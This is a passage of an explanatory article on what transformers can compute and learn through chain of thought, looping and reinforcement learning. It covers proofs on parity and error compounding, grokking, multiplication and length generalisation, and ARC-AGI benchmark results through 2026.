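Longer chains remove the limit altogether. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules, and it can carry out any algorithm. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer that feeds its output back into its input can simulate any such machine. In simulations of this type, each written step records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To identify the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer uses attention to find the machine's position and the latest symbol written there. It then looks up the rule that applies and produces the next step.

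Later proofs related the number of steps a transformer writes to the problems it can solve. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers whose chains can grow as a fixed power of the input length solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. Li and colleagues showed in the same year that about T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, because the model can work out the gates one at a time. In the construction by Kraus and colleagues, the length of the chain is proportional to the running time of the simulated machine.

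The model must generate at least about one token for each step of the algorithm, and later tokens take more computation. In standard attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of 1,000 tokens involves about 500,000 comparisons and a chain of 10,000 involves about 50 million. A real model also has a maximum text length, so it cannot literally simulate a machine with an unlimited tape, just as a laptop cannot because its memory is finite.

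Writing out intermediate steps doesn't make hard problems easy either. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a general method that is much faster than trying every group of 300. If P ≠ NP, which had not been proved when Fortnow wrote, a network can't solve every problem of this type in a manageable number of steps. But Fortnow points out that neural networks might still do well on the cases people care about, and that the same limit applies to all computers.

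These proofs answer the objection that a transformer is too shallow to reason. But most show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that the trained model will work on inputs longer than its training examples. Kraus and colleagues do prove that a transformer can learn a simulation that extends to longer inputs, but they assume an idealised model of learning and a vocabulary that grows with the problem.

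### Looping instead of writing

Some researchers think recurrence is what networks still need for general reasoning. It lets a network keep computing internally before it outputs any words. Looped transformers, like those of Kohli and colleagues, are one form of recurrence. In hidden-state reasoning, which is closely related, the model feeds its hidden state, a list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token.

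Looping raises the limit on what a network can compute only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. A four-layer block that runs four times is subject to the same limit as a sixteen-layer network, so it stays within TC⁰. The advantage Kohli and colleagues found therefore came from sharing weights rather than from computing anything outside TC⁰.

Looping suits the task of tracking the cups well if the number of loops can grow. Each loop can carry out one round of the pairing method on all the swaps at once, so ten loops can replace 1,024 written arrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of loops proportional to log n is enough for this kind of tracking. The network also needs a way to determine when to stop. The circuit in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) applies the same local rule at every point of a map until nothing changes, so it automatically runs longer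 on larger mazes.

*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* studies a similar idea in image generators, which turn noise into a picture through many small refinements. In its puzzle, coloured lines change places from stage to stage, and the generator has to colour each line correctly along its whole length. The paper proves that this is as hard as tracking the cups. With self-conditioning, the generator receives its own previous estimate at each refinement, so later refinements can build on earlier ones.

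Hidden states also carry more information than words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a hidden state may contain thousands of numbers. A model that writes out its search for a route has to follow one path at a time, as in Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search. A model that reasons in hidden states can represent several possible positions at once and advance them all together. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a two-layer transformer reasoning this way can decide whether a route exists in a number of steps roughly equal to the distance between the two points farthest apart in the graph.

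Chain of thought has the advantage in memory, because each written token stays available and the workspace grows with the length of the calculation. A looped transformer overwrites the same positions each time, so its memory stays fixed however long it runs. Engineers can enlarge the workspace by adding blank tokens, but they have to decide how many before the calculation begins. If nobody knows how to combine the steps, as with the scrambled password, looping also loses its speed advantage and needs about as many rounds as the chain has steps.

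Recurrence and chain of thought both get past the limit on what a network can compute in one pass, and neither requires giving up gradient descent. Recurrence can save a great deal of time on problems that split into parallel parts, but the theory does not support the claim that a transformer needs recurrence to carry out long calculations.

### Whether errors compound

Being able to take many steps is of little use if one of them is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun has argued since at least 2023 that this dooms models that write one token after another. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model never returns. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

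P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 37% from the first section. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. The formula is very sensitive to e, and an error rate of 0.01% would raise the chance for 1,000 steps to 90%.

The formula fits the cups quite well because a mistake lasts until the end. If the model writes a wrong arrangement on line 30, all the later swaps move the wrong cups. In other problems, the formula's assumptions matter a great deal.

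Real errors are not independent, because some problems are harder for a model than others. If a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, its average error rate is 1% per step. When each problem takes 100 steps, this model solves about 90% of them, whereas it would solve about 37% if the same error rate applied independently to every step.

A model can also notice a mistake and go back, because it can reread its written chain and contradict what it wrote earlier. Suppose it goes wrong at 1% of steps, but when it is off track, each further step has a 50% chance of putting it right. After many steps, the probability of being on track levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 98%. With only a 10% chance of repair, it levels off at about 91%. There is also usually more than one right path, since a proof can take different routes and most sentences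 can be worded in several ways. Only errors that the model fails to repair and that affect the conclusion should count towards e.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single formula with a more careful account, which treats a chain as a series of smaller questions that may depend on earlier answers. In its example, a model calculates 7 × 26 by finding 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. With the chain, a model that has learned only small multiplications, multiplication by ten and addition can solve a problem it has never seen. However, a wrong answer changes the later questions. If the model answers 15 to the first question, it will go on to calculate 150 + 42 = 192, and the error of 1 becomes an error of 10 even though the last sum is correct.

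Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of two parts. One is the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier steps had been right, and the other is the error that comes from having followed the wrong chain. What happens to the second part depends on how strongly each step reacts to mistakes in the steps before it. In a simplified version, each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor L:

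- If L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2ε, however long the chain is.
- If L = 1, the error after n steps is nε.
- If L = 2, the error after n steps is (2ⁿ − 1)ε, which after 100 steps is about 10³⁰ times ε.

A chain's length alone therefore does not determine whether it fails. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that without suitable stability conditions, the error from following the wrong chain can be arbitrarily large, even if the model is close to the right answer on every individual question.

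Some experimental evidence suggests that errors grow harmfully over successive steps in small models. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, fine-tuned three models with one to two billion weights to run standard algorithms on graphs with ten points. They compared each model's error when it was given correct earlier steps with its error when it relied on its own. The gap grew considerably as the number of steps rose from one to six. Their theoretical upper limit on the gap grew exponentially, but it described a worst case and was about 8 times the measured gap for one model and 100,000 to a million times for the other two. Results over six steps in small models are also limited evidence of what the models of 2026 do over thousands of steps.

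The same study proves that errors can shrink. A one-layer transformer learned to find the hidden coefficients of a function by writing a series of better estimates, each one step of gradient descent from the last. With the weights it learned, the influence of an earlier mistake fades, so longer chains gave better answers. The single-weight example from the start shows why. Each step there removed 40% of the remaining distance to the ideal weight of 3. An added error of 0.1 in the weight would shrink to less than 0.008 after five steps, because each step is calculated from the current estimate's error.

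LeCun's proposed system, which repeatedly improves a plan using a world model, could benefit from the same effect, but so can a model that writes one token at a time. Li and colleagues also changed how they trained their language models to make each step less sensitive to earlier errors. This reduced the amplification of errors by a factor of three to eight and raised accuracy by 3.5% on average over other methods, and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

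An outside checker can catch mistakes that the model would miss. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed Lean, a program that checks every step, although long proofs should be the worst case for LeCun's formula because one invalid step ruins them. If a complete attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a checker can identify a correct one, five independent attempts produce at least one correct answer about 90% of the time. Checking smaller pieces wastes less work, because the model redoes only the pieces that fail.

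## Whether gradient descent can find a reasoning procedure

A transformer with suitable weights can carry out any algorithm if it can write out enough steps, as the previous section explained. But training has to find those weights by following the slope of the loss, and that slope can give almost no information about where they are, even when perfect weights exist.

### Parity

The standard example is the larger switch puzzle from the first section, in which n switches are set at random and only an unknown subset of them counts towards the odd-or-even answer. Computer scientists call such a rule a parity.

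Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n units on this task, although about 1.5n units are enough to represent any parity. Learning became harder as n grew. With around 30 switches, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

They also proved a theorem that explains the failure. Write the correct answer for input x as h(x), which is either 1 or −1, and the network's output as p(x). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the average over all inputs of

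(p(x) − h(x)) × (the rate at which p(x) changes with each weight)

Only the part containing h(x) depends on which switches matter. It measures how strongly the correct answers correlate with the network's response to a change in its weights. But any two different parities are uncorrelated, because they agree on exactly half of all inputs. A single response can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated rules, just as an arrow can't point along many perpendicular axes at once. There are 2ⁿ possible parities, so if each is equally likely to be the right one,

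average squared signal ≤ G²/2ⁿ

Here the signal is the part of the gradient that distinguishes the true parity from the others, and G² is the average squared size of the network's response.

With 30 switches, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so the signal is typically no larger than G/33,000. The random error in a gradient estimated from N examples shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so detecting a signal this small would take roughly a billion examples for a single step. With 100 switches, it would take about 10³⁰. The bound applies to every network design, so making the network deeper or wider would not avoid it.

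The theorem is narrower than it may sound. The difficulty comes from not knowing which switches count, and a suitable recurrent network can learn the version in which they all do. Other methods can easily find the relevant switches, because each example is an equation about them, and a few dozen such equations are enough for 30 switches. The Ingenia theorem, by contrast, was supposed to cover every way of learning from examples.

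The difficulty of learning parities doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail to learn them. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a good enough algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of individual inputs, and that gradient descent could probably learn one from a carefully designed starting point. But nobody trains language models from such a starting point, so the practical difficulty remains.

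The choice of training examples also affects how informative the gradient is. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the bound to a much wider range of rules and losses, but only for input distributions that nobody has carefully tuned. If many training examples have just one switch on, the answer to each of these shows directly whether that switch counts, and the gradient becomes informative.

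### Training on intermediate steps

Another remedy is to train the network on the intermediate steps as well as the answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) breaks the problem into a tree. With 32 relevant switches, the model writes the parity of each of 16 pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until it reaches the answer after 31 small steps.

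With 64 switches, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 relevant ones. But each of the first steps depends on one of only 2,016 pairs, and a moderate number of examples is enough to tell the right pair from a wrong one. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it always continues from correct earlier steps during training (teacher forcing). The number of examples it needs grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of switches.

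The test used 64 switches, 32 of them relevant, and 100,000 examples. A model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. A second model was trained on the steps but had to continue from its own attempts at earlier ones. It got better at the steps but never learned to give the right final answer, because one early mistake spoils everything after it. A third model solved the task with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps during training. A fourth also solved it while continuing from its own attempts, but it shut off the later steps until the earlier ones worked, and it learned the tree level by level.

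Whoever wrote out the steps for parity already had to know which switches mattered, which is the hard part of the problem. This objection is weaker for skills such as algebra, because pretraining text contains many worked solutions.

Researchers have proofs about training as well as about the network for tasks other than parity, including Ma and Sojoudi's result on route-finding. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, study classifying a new point by a majority vote among its nearest labelled neighbours, for example the nearest five. They prove that a one-layer transformer cannot always do this directly. With written steps, it can pick the nearest neighbour, mark it as used and look for the next, and gradient descent finds weights that do this in a simplified setting.

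### The globality barrier

Real tasks rarely look like parity, so it would be useful to know which of them share its difficulty. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called the globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens someone must examine together to learn anything appreciable about the answer, given how often each token occurs in the input. For a parity of k switches, with k at most half the total, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of them reveal nothing.

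In their main example, points are linked into either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and the task is to say whether two given points are connected. Someone who looks at fewer than n links learns nothing about the answer, because small pieces of one ring and of two rings look alike. The globality degree is therefore at least n. In their experiments, training time grew roughly exponentially with n, and a transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. Training time grew in a similar way for models with 25 and 85 million weights.

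They designed this task after an easier one proved misleading. On random networks of 24 links, a transformer soon answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but further tests suggested it was relying on a shortcut, such as guessing that points with many links are connected.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the problem grows. They call the "only if" part the globality barrier, and have proved it only for a variant of the ring task under particular assumptions about training. The barrier applies to training from scratch, so it doesn't directly limit a model that has already learned something relevant.

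Letting a transformer write intermediate tokens does not by itself remove the barrier, because the proof also covers the case where it gets no guidance about what to write. If the training data instead include the steps of following the ring from point to point, each step depends on only a few tokens, and transformers learn the task easily.

### Algorithms that training finds unaided

In other cases, networks have found a method that nobody showed them. The best-known early case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with answers but no steps. The network soon memorised them and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the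 unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, also appeared in the two-fact experiment.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle. For number a, the angle is 2πka/113, and the network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) at once.
2. It combines the rotations for a and b into the rotation for a + b, using the trigonometric identities taught at school.
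3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the five values of k.

If the five cosines count equally, the right answer scores 5, because each one equals 1. An answer that is one too high scores about −2. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

The sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process. The network developed the general method while still relying on memorised sums, and weight decay then removed the memorisation. Without regularisation of this kind, the network did not generalise.

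Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that transformers turn it into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and then the list repeats. Since 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the eighth power, which is the same as the second, 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 30 is 2 more than a multiple of 7.

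These results show that gradient descent can find a compact procedure when memorising would also have fitted the training data. But the problems are small and closed. The network was trained on almost a third of all possible sums in its task, and no training set could include that large a share of possible proofs or plans.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. It got less than 1% of the products completely right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, because the network learned the digits near both ends of the product but never the ones in the middle.

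The middle digits of a product depend on more of the input. In 12 × 34, the last digit comes from 2 × 4 alone. The tens digit needs 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, whose sum of 10 leaves a 0 and carries 1 into the hundreds. With four-digit numbers, a middle column adds four products plus a carry that depends on all the columns to its right. Bai and colleagues found that the network had converged to a solution that left out many of these dependencies.

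Two changes to the training fixed the problem in the same small network:

- They first trained it with the working written out, then removed a few more tokens of the working in each pass through the data until none remained. The network ended up with 100% accuracy while writing only the answer.
- They left out the working but added a second loss, which rewarded the network for representing each column's total, including the carry. Accuracy rose to 99%.

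The network could therefore represent multiplication all along, but it lacked a gradient that led there. Bai and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95%, so their result does not show a fixed limit on transformers.

A much smaller change, putting spaces between digits, can also make a large difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, with extra examples that involve many carries. With the spaces, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products right. Without them, the one run they tried got 1%. The network worked out the carry at the space before each digit. When they copied the state at one such space from another multiplication with a different carry, the digit usually changed to match. They suggest that spaces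 help because the network doesn't need those positions for anything else, but they have not ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that more positions allow.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range connections come from writing the numbers in a line and asking for the answer at once, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated exchanges between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for one exchange from numbers of two to six bits. When run repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 bits long (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

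Wei gave the network a lot of help. The grid already contained all the partial products, and each training example showed the correct next state, so gradient descent only had to find one local rule, not the plan for using it. Transformers trained the same way also learned the single step perfectly, but they failed when repeating it on larger grids because the way their attention spread over the cells depended on the grid's size.

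### Longer problems than those in training

Length generalisation, which means solving longer instances of a problem than any seen in training, is a good test of whether a network has learned a procedure or only the results it usually gives. Having the model write out its steps does not guarantee length generalisation. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to follow links around rings of 24 points to a target 6 links away. It did this perfectly but failed when the target was 12 links away, even though the input was no longer. When they hid all the written steps except the latest, so that every step looked the same whatever its number, the model succeeded at the greater distance. The same idea let models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits generalise to between 50 and 55 bits, and models trained on addition of up to 10 digits generalise to 18.

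Kraus and colleagues explain why the format of the steps can matter so much. They study procedures built from operations that carry over to any length, mainly counting tokens and looking at positions a fixed distance away. They prove that if the vocabulary is finite, such procedures, even with chain of thought, stay within TC⁰, the class that limits a single pass. A long chain then computes nothing that a constant-depth circuit could not compute directly. If tracking five cups lies outside TC⁰, as theorists expect, the learner Kraus and colleagues consider will not reliably track the cups through longer series of swaps.

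The chain has two weaknesses on long problems. The model has to find its place in the workspace again, and then find the latest value written there among many older ones. Kraus and colleagues remove the first weakness by giving every position its own marker token, and the second by recording changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain records the changes 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 1, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The model can find this by counting, without identifying the most recent entry. With both techniques and an unlimited supply of markers, a chain can simulate any Turing machine, and the procedure carries over to longer inputs.

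Both theorems assume an idealised learner that picks a simple transformer from those that fit all training examples up to a certain length. The measure of simplicity favours local operations that work the same way at every position. Gradient descent may not make the same choice, so the negative theorem does not rule out a trained transformer that can track cups over longer series, and the positive one does not guarantee that training will succeed. The unlimited vocabulary is less of a problem, because a real model processes a limited amount of text and needs only enough markers to cover it.

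The predictions held up fairly well in practice. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on sequences of up to 30 tokens. With changes written down, the networks computed parity on sequences twice as long, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On the five-cup task, markers let the networks handle sequences about 1.7 times the training length, and adding changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three training runs for each format, so a typical run would do worse. Numbered markers in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on the same kind of task.

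### Rewarding only the final answer

In most successes so far, someone who already knew the procedure wrote out its steps or arranged the input to suit it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides neither kind of help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training can still produce a step-by-step method.

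In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, each with n points, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write any number of points, and stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that end is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the points written before it. Assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer correctly in one step.

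Following the links one at a time solves the task, but the reward does not single out this method. A model that mostly wandered backwards and forwards along the right chain would also reach the correct end eventually and earn almost the full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that training leads to the efficient method if enough of the problems are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If a share c of the problems are easy, the training time needed to make every step correct with probability 1 − ε grows no faster than

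n²/(cε²)

The trained model then works from any starting point, including distances it never met in training.

The same training fails without easy problems. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step an untrained model moves forward 90% of the time and jumps to a random place 10% of the time, and that after any jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a problem two steps from the end, it avoids jumping 81% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.905. Reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises the reward to 0.914, a clear signal. On a problem 100 steps from the end, the model almost always jumps at some point, so the reward is about 0.5 either way, and the same improvement raises it by only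 about 0.00003. The signal from long problems is therefore too weak for the model to learn which steps are good, much as the answer to a parity problem provides too little information about any one switch.

This also fits Abbe and colleagues' finding that room to write intermediate steps is not enough by itself. Their ring problems had no easy cases, and their models had no pretraining, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that pretraining has already given the model a slight preference for moving forwards over backwards.

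The theorems cover a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax function in its attention, and training changes only part of its weights. In further experiments on the two-chain task, the main results survived when the researchers dropped most of the simplifications. They also tried a more realistic task with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion weights. It had to find the value of a variable from a set of equations such as x = 4, y = x + 3 and z = y × 2, and earned its reward for the final answer and for keeping to the required format. The test problems all had difficulty level 15:

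- After training only on problems of level 15, the model got 52.9% right.
- After training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, it got 96.2% right.
- After training on levels 1 to 10, it got 91.6% right, although it had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test.

Training only on very easy problems did not work either. In a restricted version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target variable and then calculating forwards. No one had shown the trained model this procedure during reinforcement learning, though it had surely seen similar ones in pretraining.

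### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or draw it out?

That last qualification is the subject of a wider dispute. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already had, then the model's reasoning comes mainly from pretraining, and reinforcement learning could never improve it much further.

Researchers often test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. If one model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, and another always solves seven and never solves the other three, the second has a much higher pass@1, at 70% against 10%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the first solves all ten and the second still solves only seven.

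Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

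Many attempts do give a weak model more chances to guess. Someone who guesses a whole number from 0 to 999 at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. But the pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where a guess rarely passes the tests, so lucky guesses probably don't fully explain it. A stronger objection is that the experiment shows what particular training runs did, and a longer run on different problems could do more.

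Nvidia's ProRL project tried this in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks, and tried to stop it from settling too early on a narrow range of answers. The trained model beat the original at many values of k, and solved some kinds of problem on which the original had failed at every attempt. The original model had already learned from a larger model's written reasoning, so ProRL did not start from a model with only ordinary pretraining.

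In a 2025 experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues looked more directly at how a new ability might arise. They first taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. This taught the model to combine the operations it already knew, including in longer combinations than it had trained on. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor supervised training on examples of the combinations had this effect.

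Ran-Milo and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose pretraining data they knew exactly. They pretrained it only on written solutions to easier equation problems, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems at levels up to 20. The model solved 84.8% of the level 20 test problems. It still solved 78.7% of them when the mixture stopped at level 17, but only 43.2% when reinforcement learning used level 20 alone.

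Both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right, because they are describing different things. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 30% of the time. It will complete 20 steps correctly about once in 30 billion attempts, so no realistic number of attempts would reveal an ability to solve such problems. But it solves one-step problems often enough for reinforcement learning to improve that step. Once each step is 99% reliable, the model completes all 20 about 82% of the time. Training has strengthened a step the model could already take, and the model can now solve problems that had been out of its reach. This works only if training on easier problems improves something that the harder ones also need. If a hard problem needs an idea that never appears in the model's attempts, rewarding correct answers cannot reinforce that idea.

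## Unfamiliar puzzles and unsolved problems

How much a model can gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on how far its attempts can depart from its training data. A system interpolates when it handles a case that lies between cases it trained on, and extrapolates when the case lies outside their range. A network trained on the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 interpolates when it estimates the square of 4.5 and extrapolates when it estimates the square of 20. Invention means producing a concept or method that neither the training data nor the problem supplies. The mathematicians who first calculated with the square root of −1 invented something in this sense.

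"Between" has a clear meaning for single numbers but not for images or text. Suppose every pixel in a 784-pixel image has a random brightness, and a network trains on 1,000 such images. A new image has a 99.8% chance of falling within the range of the training images on any one pixel, but only about a 21% chance of doing so on all 784. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that, under a stricter definition, new data with more than about 100 dimensions almost never lie between the training examples.

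People who say that networks only interpolate usually mean that networks interpolate within some internal description of the data, so the claim depends on which description the network has learned. The network Nanda and colleagues studied placed numbers on a circle, and in that description a sum it had never seen was an ordinary case. A critic can explain any success afterward by supposing that the network had a suitable description, so the claim is testable only if the critic says in advance what the network will fail at.

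It is also hard to show that a problem was not in the training data. Developers rarely publish this data, which can contain trillions of tokens, and a search for the exact wording would miss a translation or the same problem with different names. Developers can also generate practice problems that resemble a well-known test. Hidden test questions help, but they may follow the same rules as published ones. Unsolved problems are better evidence because nobody has published the answers, though someone may have unpublished work on the problems.

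### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, has made the most detailed case that networks need something besides gradient descent to cope with new problems. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. With near-infinite examples, even a program that copies the most similar past case could play video games better than people.
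2. Skill at a task therefore does not measure intelligence. Intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into success at tasks that nobody prepared it for.
3. A deep network is a smooth curve that gradient descent fits to data and that stays fixed afterwards. It can retrieve and blend stored patterns, so it copes only with cases similar to its training data.
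4. New tasks require a system to recombine what it knows into a new program on the spot. Reasoning of this kind depends on whether two structures match exactly, whereas a smooth curve compares things by degree.
5. Gradient descent is bad at finding exact programs. A search through possible programs can find one from a few examples, and a sorting program found this way would work on lists of any length.
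6. AI therefore needs program search, with deep learning to guide it.

Chollet is right that data can produce skill, as the chess tables showed. His definition of intelligence is a choice, but a reasonable one. A teacher would set a new problem to find out whether a student understands a subject or has memorised three years of exam questions.

The claim about smooth curves is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. As evidence, he says that language models without a code interpreter get addition right only about 70% of the time. But that figure describes particular models, and earlier sections described networks that learned to follow chains of variables and to carry digits. A model that writes out its steps also isn't applying a single smooth curve, because each pass starts from the discrete tokens it has already produced.

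Chollet accepts part of this. He counts chain of thought as a search for a program in natural language, and groups it with other methods that let a system adapt to the problem in front of it. His conclusion is therefore ambiguous. Gradient descent can supply the ingredient he says is missing if a network can learn to search, but it is not enough on its own if engineers have to write the search themselves.

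### The ARC puzzles

Chollet released a test of these ideas in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of the kind that people are born with, and no language or facts. A simple puzzle of this type might have three examples:

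- A 3 × 3 grid has a blue cell at the top left. In the output, the whole left column is blue.
- A 4 × 4 grid has a red cell at the top of the third column. In the output, the whole third column is red.
- A 5 × 5 grid has a green cell in the centre. In the output, the centre cell and the two cells below it are green.

The new input is a 10 × 10 grid with a yellow cell and a blue cell in different columns. "Fill the column" fits the first two examples but not the third. "Extend each coloured cell down to the bottom edge" fits all of them and can also be applied to two cells, although no example had two.

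A program search would try combinations of basic operations, such as rotating, recolouring and extending downwards, until one reproduced every example. With 20 operations there are 8,000 three-step programs, which a computer can test quickly, but about 10 trillion ten-step programs. Chollet wants a trained network to suggest which programs to try, much as an experienced programmer considers only a handful of approaches.

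### How the scores rose

According to Chollet, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10% when they answered without working through the problem first. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet saw the first signs of real fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new situations, but objected that the cost made it look like brute force.

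In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, introduced ARC-AGI-2. It kept the same format, but the puzzles needed longer reasoning and took people about five minutes each. Chollet expected that solving them would require more than the methods of the time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the top score in that year's competition as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By late December, the company Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize's results page lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The competition requires systems to run offline on limited hardware, and its winning score in 2026 was 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

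ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best score rose very quickly:

- 0.51% at the launch in March
- 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on July 9
- 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24
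- 99.95% for GPT-6 on September 2
- 100% for GPT-6.2 on November 17

The highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In another setup, the developer's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup and 99.9% with the additional software. Faisal gives 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and says that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 earlier, in July. The additional software gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, but it contains no knowledge of the games and makes no plans, so it seems unlikely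 to be the missing source of reasoning.

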